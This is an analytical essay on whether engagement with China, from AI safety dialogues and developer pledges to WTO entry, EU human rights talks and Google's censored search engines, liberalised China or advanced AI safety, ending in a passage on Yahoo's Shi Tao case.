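# Does engagement with Chinese AI companies and government bodies make China freer or AI safer?

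## What counts as engagement, and what is it meant to change?

In debates about artificial intelligence, engagement with China means sustained contact with Chinese companies, researchers or officials through trade, joint research, shared pledges or talks. Governments, companies and researchers outside China disagree about whether this is wiser than cutting ties. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States and China together account for most of the world's AI development. The choice therefore affects people well beyond the two countries.

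People who favour engagement claim that it promotes political liberalisation and shared norms for safer AI. Political liberalisation here means lasting gains in freedom of speech, information and association, and in legal protection from the state, whether or not elections follow. Long before AI mattered, American policymakers hoped that trade would liberalise China in this way. Norms are common expectations about how developers or states should behave, whether or not they are law.

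### Forms of contact

Trade is the oldest form of engagement. A foreign company may sell chips or software to a Chinese developer, or try to buy the developer. The US and Chinese governments now both regulate this trade. The first Trump administration began restricting chip sales to China in 2020. By Siddiqui and colleagues' count, the Biden administration widened those export controls four times. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover deploying restricted models abroad but exempt access through an application programming interface, where customers send requests to a model that the developer runs.

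Running a service inside China commits a foreign company to much more than a sale does. Anyone who legally launches a model there must first file it with the internet regulator and meet its standards, as China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains. Those standards include political censorship, so a chatbot operator has to build censorship into its product, while a chip seller does not.

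Joint research ranges from collaboration to borrowing. Singapore has worked with a Beijing laboratory on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Another Chinese laboratory ran its own risk tests using software written by Britain's AI safety institute, which required no partnership.

Company pledges are promises that developers make in public. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, also called the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model nears that level. The Chinese start-up Zhipu was one of the original signatories.

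Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Examples are the US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024 and the first China–UK dialogue on AI, which the newsletter AI Safety in China recorded. Track 2 talks are between unofficial experts, who may report to their governments. The main example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The distinction is less clear in practice, since Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads the Tsinghua University centre that has long held such dialogues with American think tanks.

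Taking part in international bodies and summits is the most formal kind of contact. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk at the British summit of November 2023, co-sponsored a US-led United Nations resolution on AI in 2024, and has since launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

These forms of engagement need to be judged separately. A chip sale adds to China's computing power but offers little opportunity to argue about safety, while a Track 2 meeting consists almost entirely of argument and produces no binding commitments.

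### The Chinese side

- Private developers build most of the leading Chinese models. They include the technology giants Alibaba and ByteDance and the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, which also goes by Z.ai.
- State-backed laboratories, chiefly the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), do research and test models for risks.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates both online content and AI services. The standards committee TC260, which writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards, sits under it.
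- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions launched in February 2025, represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes.
- The foreign ministry conducts diplomacy, while the commerce ministry and the state planning agency decide what technology and which companies may leave the country.

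Private developers' autonomy matters because a pledge from a company that cannot act independently is really a pledge from the state. The state has considerable formal power over these companies. USCC (2021), the commission that advises the US Congress on China, reported that any firm with three or more Communist Party members on its staff must set up a party committee. Von Carnap (2025), in *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics*, also points to "golden shares", small state holdings that carry special rights, and concludes that real autonomy is doubtful. Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to assist state intelligence work. The data vendor WireScreen (2026) traced the shareholders of five AI start-ups and found that founders, technology platforms and the state held stakes in all five, in different proportions.

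Beijing used its power openly in 2026. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in April the planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based start-up with Beijing roots, although Manus's website already described it as part of Meta. By July, officials had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). InternetUA (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now face limits on foreign travel, and that some executives' spouses and children also need permission. The travel limits directly affect engagement, because a researcher who needs permission to go abroad cannot simply accept an invitation to a workshop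 there.

Still, the state does not fully control Chinese AI companies. Legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) found that legal and institutional restrictions limit the data that Chinese authorities share with AI firms, and that the firms often have reason to prefer other data. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes companies as subject to "constraints and prods" but not fully driven by officials. This suggests that a Chinese developer has some discretion over matters the party has not claimed, such as how to test whether a model would help with weapons, and very little over political content, foreign ownership or the export of its technology.

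### Liberalisation and safety can come apart

Zhipu, for example, signed the Seoul commitments and regularly sends representatives to international meetings on AI safety. But when China Media Project asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model about Taiwan's democratisation in 2025, the reply was that "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan". So a company can join a foreign safety pledge while its product repeats the party line. If Zhipu dropped the political filter and released the model as an open-weight one, which anyone can download, modify and run, and which nobody can recall, Chinese readers would gain information. If the company had also skipped its safety tests, people looking for help with a weapon might gain information too, so the release would be a gain for freedom but a loss for safety.

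The phrase "open public discourse" has the same ambiguity, since it can mean technical debate or political speech. Chinese scientists argue in public about whether AI could destroy humanity. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, the laboratory director Wen Gao called human-level AI a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, pressed for an urgent shift of research towards safety. A scientist who asked at the same conference whether AI censorship was itself a danger to the public would be testing the freedom of political speech, and evidence that the technical debate has grown livelier doesn't show how that question would be received.

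### The two meanings of anquan

Much of the confusion comes from the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security" and in official use also covers political stability. Article 1 of the 2015 National Security Law, which DigiChina published in English, ties national security to defending "the people's democratic dictatorship regime". Article 3 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in a translation by CSET (2025), puts cybersecurity work under the party's leadership.

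The breadth of *anquan* affects what developers must test for. A standard that the CAC released in March 2025 in the name of AI *anquan* requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and guard against 31 risks. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". According to China Media Project, sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

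But the word does not always mean that. In a July 2024 policy decision, party leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. They listed it with food safety, drug safety and biosecurity, and put online content in a separate section. Sheehan infers that they had large-scale public dangers in mind, though it remained unclear which ones.

Analysts disagree about which reading applies to a pledge on AI *anquan* that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, took it as a sign of agreement with foreign developers on catastrophic risk. China Media Project objects that ten of the signatories also contributed to the CAC's content standard, and concludes that they probably understood the pledge in the party's sense. The objection is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a company that helped to write a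 censorship standard can still use the same word differently elsewhere. The risks a document lists, the body that issued it and the tests it requires are better evidence of what it means by *anquan* than the word itself.

### Four routes to a norm

If a Chinese laboratory or ministry adopts a safety practice that foreigners have urged on it, engagement may or may not be the reason. Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, and two studies are especially useful. Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, asked why European states accepted new rules on citizenship and minorities. Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, asked why China joined arms-control bodies between 1980 and 2000 when doing so brought it no obvious gain in power. Together they suggest four ways such a change can happen.

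Persuasion means changing someone's mind about cause and effect, or right and wrong, by argument and without coercion. Checkel expected it to work best on newcomers with few settled beliefs, in private, when the persuader belongs to a group they want to join and argues instead of lecturing. If that is right, contact should do more for AI safety than for liberalisation. AI risk was a new subject, and Chinese computer scientists share a profession with the foreigners who raised it. The party's views on censorship are old and firm, and foreign criticism of them tends to be public. Checkel offered his two cases, Germany and Ukraine, as a check on the idea's plausibility rather than a rigorous test.

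An actor can imitate others for status without changing its mind. It copies what respected members of a group do, either because it does not yet know the rules or because it wants their approval. Chinese officials have publicly worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and Sheehan notes that signing the Bletchley declaration secured China a place in the discussions, whatever officials thought of the text.

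Self-interest can produce the same behaviour without foreign prompting. Sheehan and Singer (2025) observe in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. Chinese leaders therefore have their own reason to want an off switch. Contact can still matter if it brings information that changes how they judge the risk, such as a foreign test result that a Chinese laboratory can repeat.

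The last route is bargaining or pressure, in which the actor adopts the norm to win a concession or avoid a penalty.

How a laboratory came to adopt a norm affects how long the norm will last. A laboratory persuaded that testing is worthwhile should keep testing after contact ends. One that tests to win approval needs someone to keep watching, and one that struck a bargain will want the other side to keep doing its part. If a Chinese actor would have done the same thing at the same time without any contact, engagement did not cause it, however many meetings came before.

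### Telling the routes apart

Four kinds of evidence help. The table sets out what each route would lead one to expect.

| Route | Timing | Wording | Cost | When nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | After sustained argument, perhaps with a delay | Reasons in the actor's own terms | Accepts some without payment | Behaviour continues |
| Imitation for status | Around summits and other public occasions | Close copy of the foreign text | Little beyond what an audience can see | Behaviour fades |
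| Self-interest | Follows domestic events or new information | Domestic vocabulary | Up to the expected benefit | Continues while it pays |
| Bargaining or pressure | After an offer or a threat | Negotiated text | Accepted in return for something | Lapses where nobody can check |

Timing is the easiest to establish, and it is mostly useful for ruling out causes. In September 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, an advisory committee of China's science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control." The summit therefore cannot have introduced the idea, though earlier contact may have.

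AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that the December 2024 pledge closely mirrors the Seoul commitments, so the Chinese drafters are unlikely to have worked in isolation. But the similarity doesn't show whether they were convinced by the commitments or only wanted to look respectable.

Engagement's influence is easier to see when a government or company makes a sacrifice. During the 1990s China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests and accepted tighter rules on landmines. Both decisions went against the interests of the Chinese army, which wanted to finish its test programme and made money from selling mines. Ambrosetti (2010), reviewing Johnston's book, describes diplomats looking for compromises that would spare China the disapproval of other states, including non-Western ones. Over the same period China rebuffed appeals on human rights and refused to sign the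 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. These arms control decisions are the clearest older case of China making a sacrifice to accept a security norm without liberalising. The AI equivalent would be a developer delaying a profitable release because a model failed a test. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't meet that standard, because it placed no new requirements on its signatories.

But what a state gives up by cooperating does not by itself show whether it was persuaded or pressured, and Ambrosetti thinks Johnston distinguished the two too confidently. In his view, a state's reputation is tied to its material power, and Johnston never fully ruled out the rival explanation that China joined its neighbours' security forum to counter American pressure.

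The strongest evidence, and the hardest to get, is how people behave when foreigners aren't watching. Checkel interviewed 85 people, some of them twice, on the theory that someone who only pretends to be convinced will give different reasons in different settings. Johnston also relied on interviews and, according to another review by Olson (2012), admitted that secrecy around Chinese security policy makes such research difficult. For AI, the nearest substitute is to compare what Chinese bodies tell foreigners with what they tell each other. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that CnAISDA's website existed only in English. By contrast, TC260 released the second version of its AI risk framework at a domestic cybersecurity event in September 2025, a week before a United Nations meeting that would have given it a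 foreign audience. The first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for domestic readers, even though it has an official English translation.

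## Was engagement with China meant to liberalise it, and did it fail?

In early 2000 China was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Bill Clinton wanted Congress to grant it permanent normal trading status so that American exporters would benefit. Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, promised sales and jobs, and then argued that membership would change China from within. Critics and defenders of engagement still quote the speech, because Clinton spelled out how trade would lead to freedom:

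1. Foreign competition would speed up growth and shrink the state-owned industries.
2. People who left those industries would stop depending on the government for their jobs, homes, schools and clinics, so the Communist Party would have fewer ways to control them.
3. Cheaper phones and modems would bring in information that the party could not keep out.
4. People with choices and information would "demand a greater say".
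5. The party would have to face the question of political reform sooner, and with stronger reasons to accept it.

Clinton was most confident about the internet. China had 9 million internet addresses, up from 2 million a year earlier, and he joked that controlling them would be like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall" (Jell-O is a gelatine dessert). The evidence for the last step was thinner. It came from Shenyang, an industrial city where factory closures had led to a large protest. The local government had then allowed limited local elections, with the party still choosing the candidates. A party official there said the aim was to "improve social control". Clinton thought such officials would find they could not take freedom back, but the remark fits just as well with a party that gives up only what helps it stay in charge.

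The reasoning had academic support, as Joseph Nye, a Pentagon official under Clinton, described in *The View From China* (2018), a set of essays from the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Theories of modernisation suggested that a growing middle class would demand more liberties as a country's income approached $10,000 a head. South Korea had recently followed roughly that path.

### What officials expected

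James Mann, an American journalist, attacked the idea in *The China Fantasy* (2007). He described a belief that growth would "lead inexorably to an opening of China's political system" (quoted in Johnston, 2019, *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*). Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both served in the Obama administration, made the criticism mainstream with "The China Reckoning" (2018). They wrote that diplomacy and commerce had brought neither political nor economic openness. Vice President Mike Pence made much the same complaint that October.

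Aaron Friedberg, a former adviser to Vice President Dick Cheney, argued in a 2018 essay that optimists had overrated the forces pushing China towards democracy and underrated the party's determination to keep power. He also thought they had failed to see how threatening liberal principles were to China's rulers, and that engagement was too profitable for its supporters to question closely. He added that some people, including Mann, had seen this coming. He later made the case at book length in *Getting China Wrong*.

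Johnston, cited earlier on arms control, replies that the critics have misdescribed the policy. In this account, American officials predicted that Chinese society would become more liberal, with more varied interests and higher expectations of government, but not that the state would follow. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told senators in 1997 that progress on rights would be "gradual, at best" and "by no means inevitable". Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, said the same year that commercial diplomacy was "not an adequate human rights policy". Even the head of the US-China Business Council, lobbying for the trade bill in 2000, testified that it would not create a multi-party democracy in Beijing.

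Neil Thomas reached a slightly different conclusion in MacroPolo's *Matters of Record* (2019), after reading four of Clinton's speeches on China, his memoir and his administration's seven national security strategies. The strategies dealt mainly with trade, weapons proliferation and regional security. In them, the administration sought "progress" on human rights in China but never mentioned democratising it, and its plans for promoting democracy focused on places such as Russia and eastern Europe. Thomas suggests that the March 2000 speech was more stirring than the other three because Clinton had to win over a sceptical Congress. Still, Thomas finds a genuine expectation of some liberalisation. In his 2004 memoir, Clinton recalled thinking in 1997 that modern life would force China to become more open.

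Thomas's reading fits the record better than Johnston's. Clinton said in early 1997 that nobody in China could hold back the spirit of liberty, any more than the Berlin Wall could stay up, and added, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston takes this as a prediction of pressure on the regime, but that is a generous reading, because Clinton was comparing China with a regime that fell. George H. W. Bush, Clinton's predecessor, wrote in 1998 that commercial incentives made the move to democracy "inexorable", the word that Mann's critics call a caricature. In May 2000, according to USINFO's *Excerpts* (2000), Clinton called the moral and national security arguments for the trade bill "far, far more important" than the economic ones, though he admitted that the bill offered a chance and no guarantee.

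The two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. In their reply to critics, Campbell and Ratner denied having called engagement an utter failure or policymakers naive. They said that American policy had rested on modest expectations of gradual reform, though their original article had accused engagement's supporters of foreseeing "inevitable and increasing openness". Officials hoped for some political liberalisation, but they usually hedged that hope and cared more about other goals.

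In 1993 Clinton tied China's trading status to its human rights record, then dropped the condition. Stapleton Roy, the ambassador in Beijing at the time, blames the condition's failure on fighting in Washington between officials defending trade and officials defending human rights. Winston Lord, who had worked on China policy at the State Department, later testified that Clinton's focus on the economic benefits of engagement undermined the department's human rights efforts. Johnston concludes that engagement can hardly be blamed for missing a goal that policymakers never took very seriously. This defends the officials' forecasts better than their policy, because Clinton and Berger both said that change would need outside pressure as well as trade. If Washington then applied little pressure, it neglected one of the two things they had said were needed.

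### Which steps held

China's economy grew enormously. But in his speech, Clinton himself credited China with lifting more than 200 million people out of extreme poverty in the two decades before it joined the WTO, so membership can only have added to a process that China's own reforms had started. The economy also continued to open after 2001, though unevenly. Johnston reports that China's official tariffs fell most sharply after it joined, but that between 2014 and 2018 barriers to trade in services fell in eight sectors, rose in ten and stayed the same in four.

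The state also retreated from daily life. By 1997, Albright could already cite more choice of work, more social mobility and better access to information. These gains in personal freedom would have mattered to people who had lived under the old system of state workplaces. But they fall short of political liberalisation, because none of them protects a person from the state. The party has also regained influence in private companies, partly through the party committees and golden shares described earlier.

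Clinton's forecast about information has turned out to be the least accurate. He said that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to the wall, but Nye, who defends much of the policy, concedes that the party proved "quite adept" at it. Foreign internet companies such as Google played a part in this.

There is some evidence that attitudes changed. Johnston cites opinion studies in which educated young people in cities, employees of joint ventures and people with experience of the outside world tend to be more liberal and less nationalistic than other Chinese people, as engagement's supporters predicted. These studies are weaker evidence that contact caused the change, since people who were already liberal may be more likely to travel or seek work with a foreign firm.

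The argument failed at its last step, because more liberal citizens did not produce a more liberal state. The party had options besides reform. Friedberg describes how China's leaders used co-optation, coercion and indoctrination to keep control while benefiting from the global economy. Thomas Christensen, a former State Department official, and Patricia Kim argue in the same debate that liberal ideas remain powerful in China, and that this is why the party spends so much on countering them. If they are right, the demand for a greater say exists, and the party has learned to contain it.

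South Korea and Taiwan, the examples that encouraged American optimists, were poor guides to this step. Both depended on the United States for their defence, which gave Washington leverage it never had over Beijing. Christensen and Kim write that Taiwan would almost certainly not be a free and wealthy democracy without American support.

### What the long-run trend can show

The fullest measure of political freedom over time is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a dataset built on the judgements of country experts. In its data, Johnston finds essentially no change in China's civil and political rights over the years of engagement, and considerable decline in some areas under Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012. The clearest example is the mass internment of Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region. There has been no sign of recovery since, and in June 2025 the European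 Union was still complaining to Beijing about the "ongoing deterioration" of fundamental freedoms.

This flat trend followed by a decline shows no lasting gains, which counts against the claim that engagement liberalised China. But it does not show what effect engagement had, because three different explanations would produce much the same trend. Contact may have had no effect on the state. It may have encouraged openness, but not enough to overcome a more capable police and censorship system. Or trade may have made China less free by giving the party more money to spend on control.

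To choose between them, we would need to know how China would have developed without engagement, and Johnston complains that critics rarely say. He suggests a poorer, heavily armed China, still under a ruthless Leninist party, shut out of world markets and with few foreign contacts. That is plausible but speculative, and most of it concerns the security of the United States. On whether Chinese people would have had fewer rights, the best case for engagement is that isolation would have left the party in power anyway while cutting people off from foreign ideas. Nye prefers to wait, because he thinks modernisation theory may need many more decades for a proper test. He may be right, but a forecast with no date is a weak basis for policy.

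Other writers explain China's disappointing turn mainly by its domestic politics. Christensen and Kim date the turn to the 2008 financial crisis and note that well-placed party members were disappointed too. They argue that few of those members would have predicted in 2007 what happened over the next decade. Nye points out that Xi scrapped Deng Xiaoping's arrangements for orderly succession. On this view, engagement did not cause the reversal and could not have prevented it. By the same reasoning, engagement deserves less credit for earlier openings, since those may also have resulted from arguments inside the party. Roy writes that China changed for the better "all on its own", but his examples, students at American universities and lawyers influenced by international standards, both involve foreign contact.

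Xi alone is not to blame, because officials were reportedly closing one channel with foreign governments before he became party leader in November 2012. In AFP's *Activist predicts fewer China prisoner releases* (2014), John Kamm, an American businessman who has spent decades negotiating for the release of Chinese prisoners, described Beijing's reported decision in mid-2012 to stop accepting lists of prisoners from foreign governments.

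The case for engagement is stronger for China's behaviour abroad. In 1997 Clinton listed six areas in which contact would draw China into international arrangements: security, trade, arms control, crime and terrorism, the environment, and human rights. Johnston finds more Chinese support for existing rules in all of them except human rights, where China invokes another well-established rule, that states should not interfere in each other's internal affairs. This pattern suggests that foreign contact can help spread norms that don't threaten the party's hold on power. It doesn't show that contact caused the five improvements, some of which plainly served China's own interests.

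### Asking officials directly

Human rights dialogues are a more direct route to political change than trade. Foreign diplomats meet Chinese officials, usually in private, and ask for better treatment of particular people or for changes in the law. About a dozen governments have held such talks with China, including the United States, Japan and Chile. The European Union began in 1995, as it was moving away from resolutions criticising China at the United Nations. ECFR's *Speaking to China* attributes that shift largely to France, Germany, Italy and Spain, known in this context as the "Airbus countries" after the European aircraft maker.

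The most detailed study is Kinzelbach's *The EU's Human Rights Dialogue with China* (2015). She used classified papers from the EU's historical archives in Florence, internal evaluations obtained under access-to-documents rules, and almost seventy interviews with people in Europe, China and the United States to reconstruct each round of talks up to 2010, looking for what preceded each Chinese concession. The Ludwig Boltzmann Institute of Fundamental and Human Rights' *Human Rights Dialogues as Instruments of EU Foreign Policy* summarises her main finding that China made only tactical concessions, and made them under pressure rather than because it was persuaded. The publisher's description of the book calls the EU's impact "tenuous if not counter-productive".

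The dialogue did harm partly because Chinese officials got better at deflecting criticism. Human Rights Watch's *Underestimating Bad Faith* (2014), a review of the book, quotes Kinzelbach's remark that they had become "human rights dialogue professionals". Meanwhile the Europeans accepted one restriction after another, including Chinese control over whom they could invite to the accompanying expert seminars. They were also too ready to see success. In 2007 EU officials justified the dialogue internally by citing Chinese claims that executions had fallen, without checking the claims or asking whether the dialogue had contributed. One European participant told Kinzelbach, "I am not aware that the EU has demanded results."

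She does credit Europe with a few effects. European lobbying may have contributed to China's decision to send all death sentences to its Supreme People's Court for review. In 2011 a private letter from the leaders of Britain, Germany and France helped to free the artist Ai Weiwei shortly before the Chinese premier visited Europe. The letter was also quiet diplomacy, but it came from heads of government, concerned one man and arrived when Beijing wanted the trip to go smoothly.

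These results fit Checkel's theory of persuasion fairly well because, although the talks were private, the Chinese officials came with settled views and had no wish to join the Europeans' group. The main weakness of Kinzelbach's evidence is that the archives were European, so she could see when China gave way but had to infer why.

Later rounds give little reason to revise her verdict. The EU diplomatic service's account, EEAS's *China* (2025), records that at the fortieth round, in Brussels in June 2025, the EU again raised the cases of Gui Minhai, a Swedish bookseller serving ten years, and Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist serving life. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the EU Hold Human Rights Dialogue* (2025) mentions neither man. It describes individual court cases as purely internal affairs and lists human rights failings in Europe, including racial discrimination and police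 violence. Human Rights Watch (2025) notes that the EU had pressed both cases for years without securing Gui's release or any sign of life from Tohti.

Contact can also endanger the people it is meant to help. In 2023, Chinese authorities arrested the human rights lawyer Yu Wensheng and his wife, Xu Yan, on their way to meet the EU's delegation. In a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2024), five rights groups cited the arrests when they asked the EU to suspend its human rights dialogue with China, which had by then run for 38 rounds without any measurable benchmark. The EU had already suspended similar talks with Russia, Belarus, Syria and Myanmar.

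EU officials defend the dialogue as a channel worth having. When it resumed in 2023 after a break, EEAS's *China* (2023) welcomed the return of a "dedicated channel of communication" on human rights. This is a modest argument, and the channel's existence is not evidence that the talks achieve anything useful.

Prisoner lists offer better evidence. Governments and activists used to give Chinese officials the names of prisoners and ask what had happened to them. In 1995 John Kamm, who later founded the Dui Hua Foundation, submitted 100 names, many of them obscure. By early 1999 the Chinese justice ministry had supplied information on 70 per cent, and Dui Hua reports that more than half of the prisoners had received early release or a shorter sentence. USALI's *As China prepares to resume bilateral human rights dialogues* cites a survey that the foundation gave Congress in 2005, which found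 that being on a list tripled a prisoner's chance of clemency.

The foundation was measuring the success of its own method, and prisoners who are put on a list may differ from those who aren't. But a threefold difference is hard to dismiss, and interviews with freed prisoners and their families convinced Kamm that the 1995 list had helped dozens of prisoners. Earlier release matters a great deal to prisoners, but it didn't change the law under which the state had jailed them. The arrangement also depended on Beijing's goodwill. The justice ministry stopped supplying information in April 1999, when Washington introduced a resolution criticising China at the United Nations. The United States ended its own dialogue in late 2016.

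Because the talks were weak, Kinzelbach proposed that the EU use its arms embargo, imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, as leverage. The EU would offer to lift it if China allowed an independent investigation of the killings and stopped censoring their memory. ECFR doubts that this would work, because Beijing would see any movement on the embargo as weakness. Human Rights Watch wants European leaders to raise rights at summits and in talks on trade and security, and to state the consequences if repression continues. Both proposals would maintain contact with Chinese officials, but would move human rights out of a separate, low-level meeting and tie them to something Beijing wants.

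## Did foreign internet companies widen what people in China could read and say?

When Bill Clinton joked that controlling the internet in China would be like nailing Jell-O to the wall, he assumed that information would reach Chinese people once they were online. The foreign internet companies that entered China made the more modest prediction that they could censor what the authorities told them to and still leave users better off than Chinese services alone would. Google made this argument in the most detail, in testimony to Congress.

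### Google's case for a censored search engine

Google began offering a Chinese-language version of Google.com in 2000, with no staff or servers in China. In the autumn of 2002, Chinese users suddenly lost all access to it. The company decided against entering the market on Beijing's terms, and access largely returned within about two weeks. But Chinese internet providers kept filtering and slowing the site. By early 2006 it was unavailable about 10 per cent of the time, and its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's share of the market rose from 2.5 per cent in 2003 to 46 per cent in 2005, while Google's fell below 30 per cent.

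Those figures come from Schrage (2006), in *Testimony of Google Inc*, which Elliot Schrage, a Google vice president, gave to the House of Representatives three weeks after the company launched Google.cn. The new site ran from inside China, so it needed a licence that obliged Google to remove links to illegal content. Schrage called this self-censorship and said it ran counter to the company's basic values. He defended it with a calculation. Google estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of Chinese searches would lead to a page with results missing, and every other search would become faster and more reliable. He also promised three safeguards:

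- Google.cn would tell users whenever it had removed results.
- Google would not host email or blogs in China, because data stored there could fall under Chinese jurisdiction.
- The unfiltered Google.com would stay open alongside the new site.

Schrage wanted the profits too, and said so. He also promised that Google would reconsider if conditions got worse.

The 2 per cent figure is weak evidence because it gives a search for the weather the same weight as a search for a massacre, and the searches in that 2 per cent were the ones that mattered for political liberalisation. Nart Villeneuve tested Google.cn at its launch and found that it left out BBC News, Human Rights Watch and the group Human Rights in China, much as Chinese search engines did (*Google.cn Filtering*, 2006).

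Chris Smith, the Republican who chaired the hearing, thought that the filtered results did harm. Google had said that some information was better than none, but Smith replied that a half-truth is a lie, "and a lie is worse than nothing" (transcript, House Committee on International Relations, *The Internet in China*, 2006). He pointed out that a search for "Tiananmen Square" returned scores of photographs of the 1989 killings on Google.com but a picture of smiling people on Google.cn.

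His objection is strongest when users don't know that anything is missing, so the removal notices mattered. A commentator quoted by Index on Censorship, a free-speech group, said in January 2010 that Google's openness had already changed how other search engines in China behaved. If so, the change did not last. Ron Deibert, director of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said in 2018 that Chinese censorship was moving towards fewer notices on all platforms.

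Companies also had more discretion than "obeying local law" suggests. Forbes (2008) reported another study by Villeneuve, which found that foreign search engines in China removed different content. Google at times blocked the BBC, which Yahoo allowed, while Yahoo sometimes filtered out Voice of America, which Google allowed. Microsoft dropped entries from the Chinese Wikipedia that even Baidu included. Villeneuve took this as a sign that officials were not handing out a common list, so each company had to guess. Deibert warned that nervous companies would guess too broadly and remove pages that the government had never blocked. Google's calculation left out this harm of engagement. But because companies were guessing, one willing to take more risk could have censored less.

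### The withdrawal

In December 2009 Google detected a sophisticated attack on its systems that it traced to China. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), a blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond, said that the attackers had also targeted at least 20 other large companies, and that one of their main goals was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They appeared to have got into only two accounts, and not to have seen the contents of any emails. Separately, Google found that outsiders had routinely accessed the accounts of dozens of users in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China, most likely through phishing or malware. Citing the attacks and a year of growing limits on online speech, Drummond announced that Google would stop censoring Google.cn, even if that meant closing it.

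After two months of talks, Google (2010) reported that Chinese officials had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement. On 22 March it began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. By June, according to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt "new approach" in Chinese censorship battle* (2010), officials were threatening to revoke its licence, and Google replaced the automatic redirection with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site. Mainland users still did not have free access because, as Human Rights First's *Google and China* pointed out, the Chinese government could censor the results itself. The government later blocked almost all of Google's services.

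For four years, Google.cn probably delivered part of what Schrage had promised: faster searches, notices when results had been removed, and some competition for Baidu. I don't know of any measurement of how much more people read as a result.

Google kept Gmail outside China as a safeguard, so the police could not order a local office to hand over an activist's messages, and somebody had to break into the account instead.

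### Dragonfly

In August 2018 The Intercept, an American news site, revealed that Google was preparing to return to China. Work on a search app for Android phones, code-named Dragonfly, had begun in spring 2017 and sped up after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met Wang Huning, a senior party official, that December. According to internal documents, the app would leave out sites that the national firewall blocked, including the BBC and Wikipedia, tell users that some results might be missing, and show no results for some searches.

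Pichai defended the idea much as Schrage had. Wired's *Google's CEO Says Tests of Censored Chinese Search Engine Turned Out Great* (2018) quotes him as saying that Google could answer "well over 99 percent" of queries. He added that people looking for cancer treatments would find useful information where they now found fakes. That would help people and might save lives, but it has nothing to do with political freedom.

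The terms had become worse since 2006. The Intercept's *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers* (2018) reported, citing people familiar with the project, that prototypes tied each search to the user's phone number. Google would run the service with a Chinese partner, whose staff could add to a list of banned terms that already included "human rights" and "student protest". One source said that the app would replace independent air pollution readings with data supplied from Beijing. Google did not comment, and the design could have changed before launch. But if these accounts are right, Google was ready to give up the protection for personal data that had been central to its 2006 argument.

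About five employees resigned over Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, according to Jack Poulson, a research scientist who was one of them. Sixteen members of Congress demanded an explanation. Google shelved the project in December 2018, according to City AM's *Google terminates Project Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China* (2019). The following July, Google vice president Karan Bhatia told the Senate, "we have terminated that", in an exchange published by Senator Hawley's office. Beijing had not approved the app when news of it became public, so Google may have given up a product it could never have launched.

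### Yahoo, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Apple

Yahoo also argued that a limited presence did more good than staying away. In 2004 Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist, used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website a summary of party instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. Yahoo gave the authorities information about the account, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets. At the 2006 hearing Smith raised a second case, that of Li Zhi, who received eight years after criticising corrupt officials online. According to Smith, Yahoo defended itself by saying it had to follow local law wherever it operated. Yahoo's users gained an email service, but it could expose them to the police in a way that Gmail, which Google kept outside China, did not.

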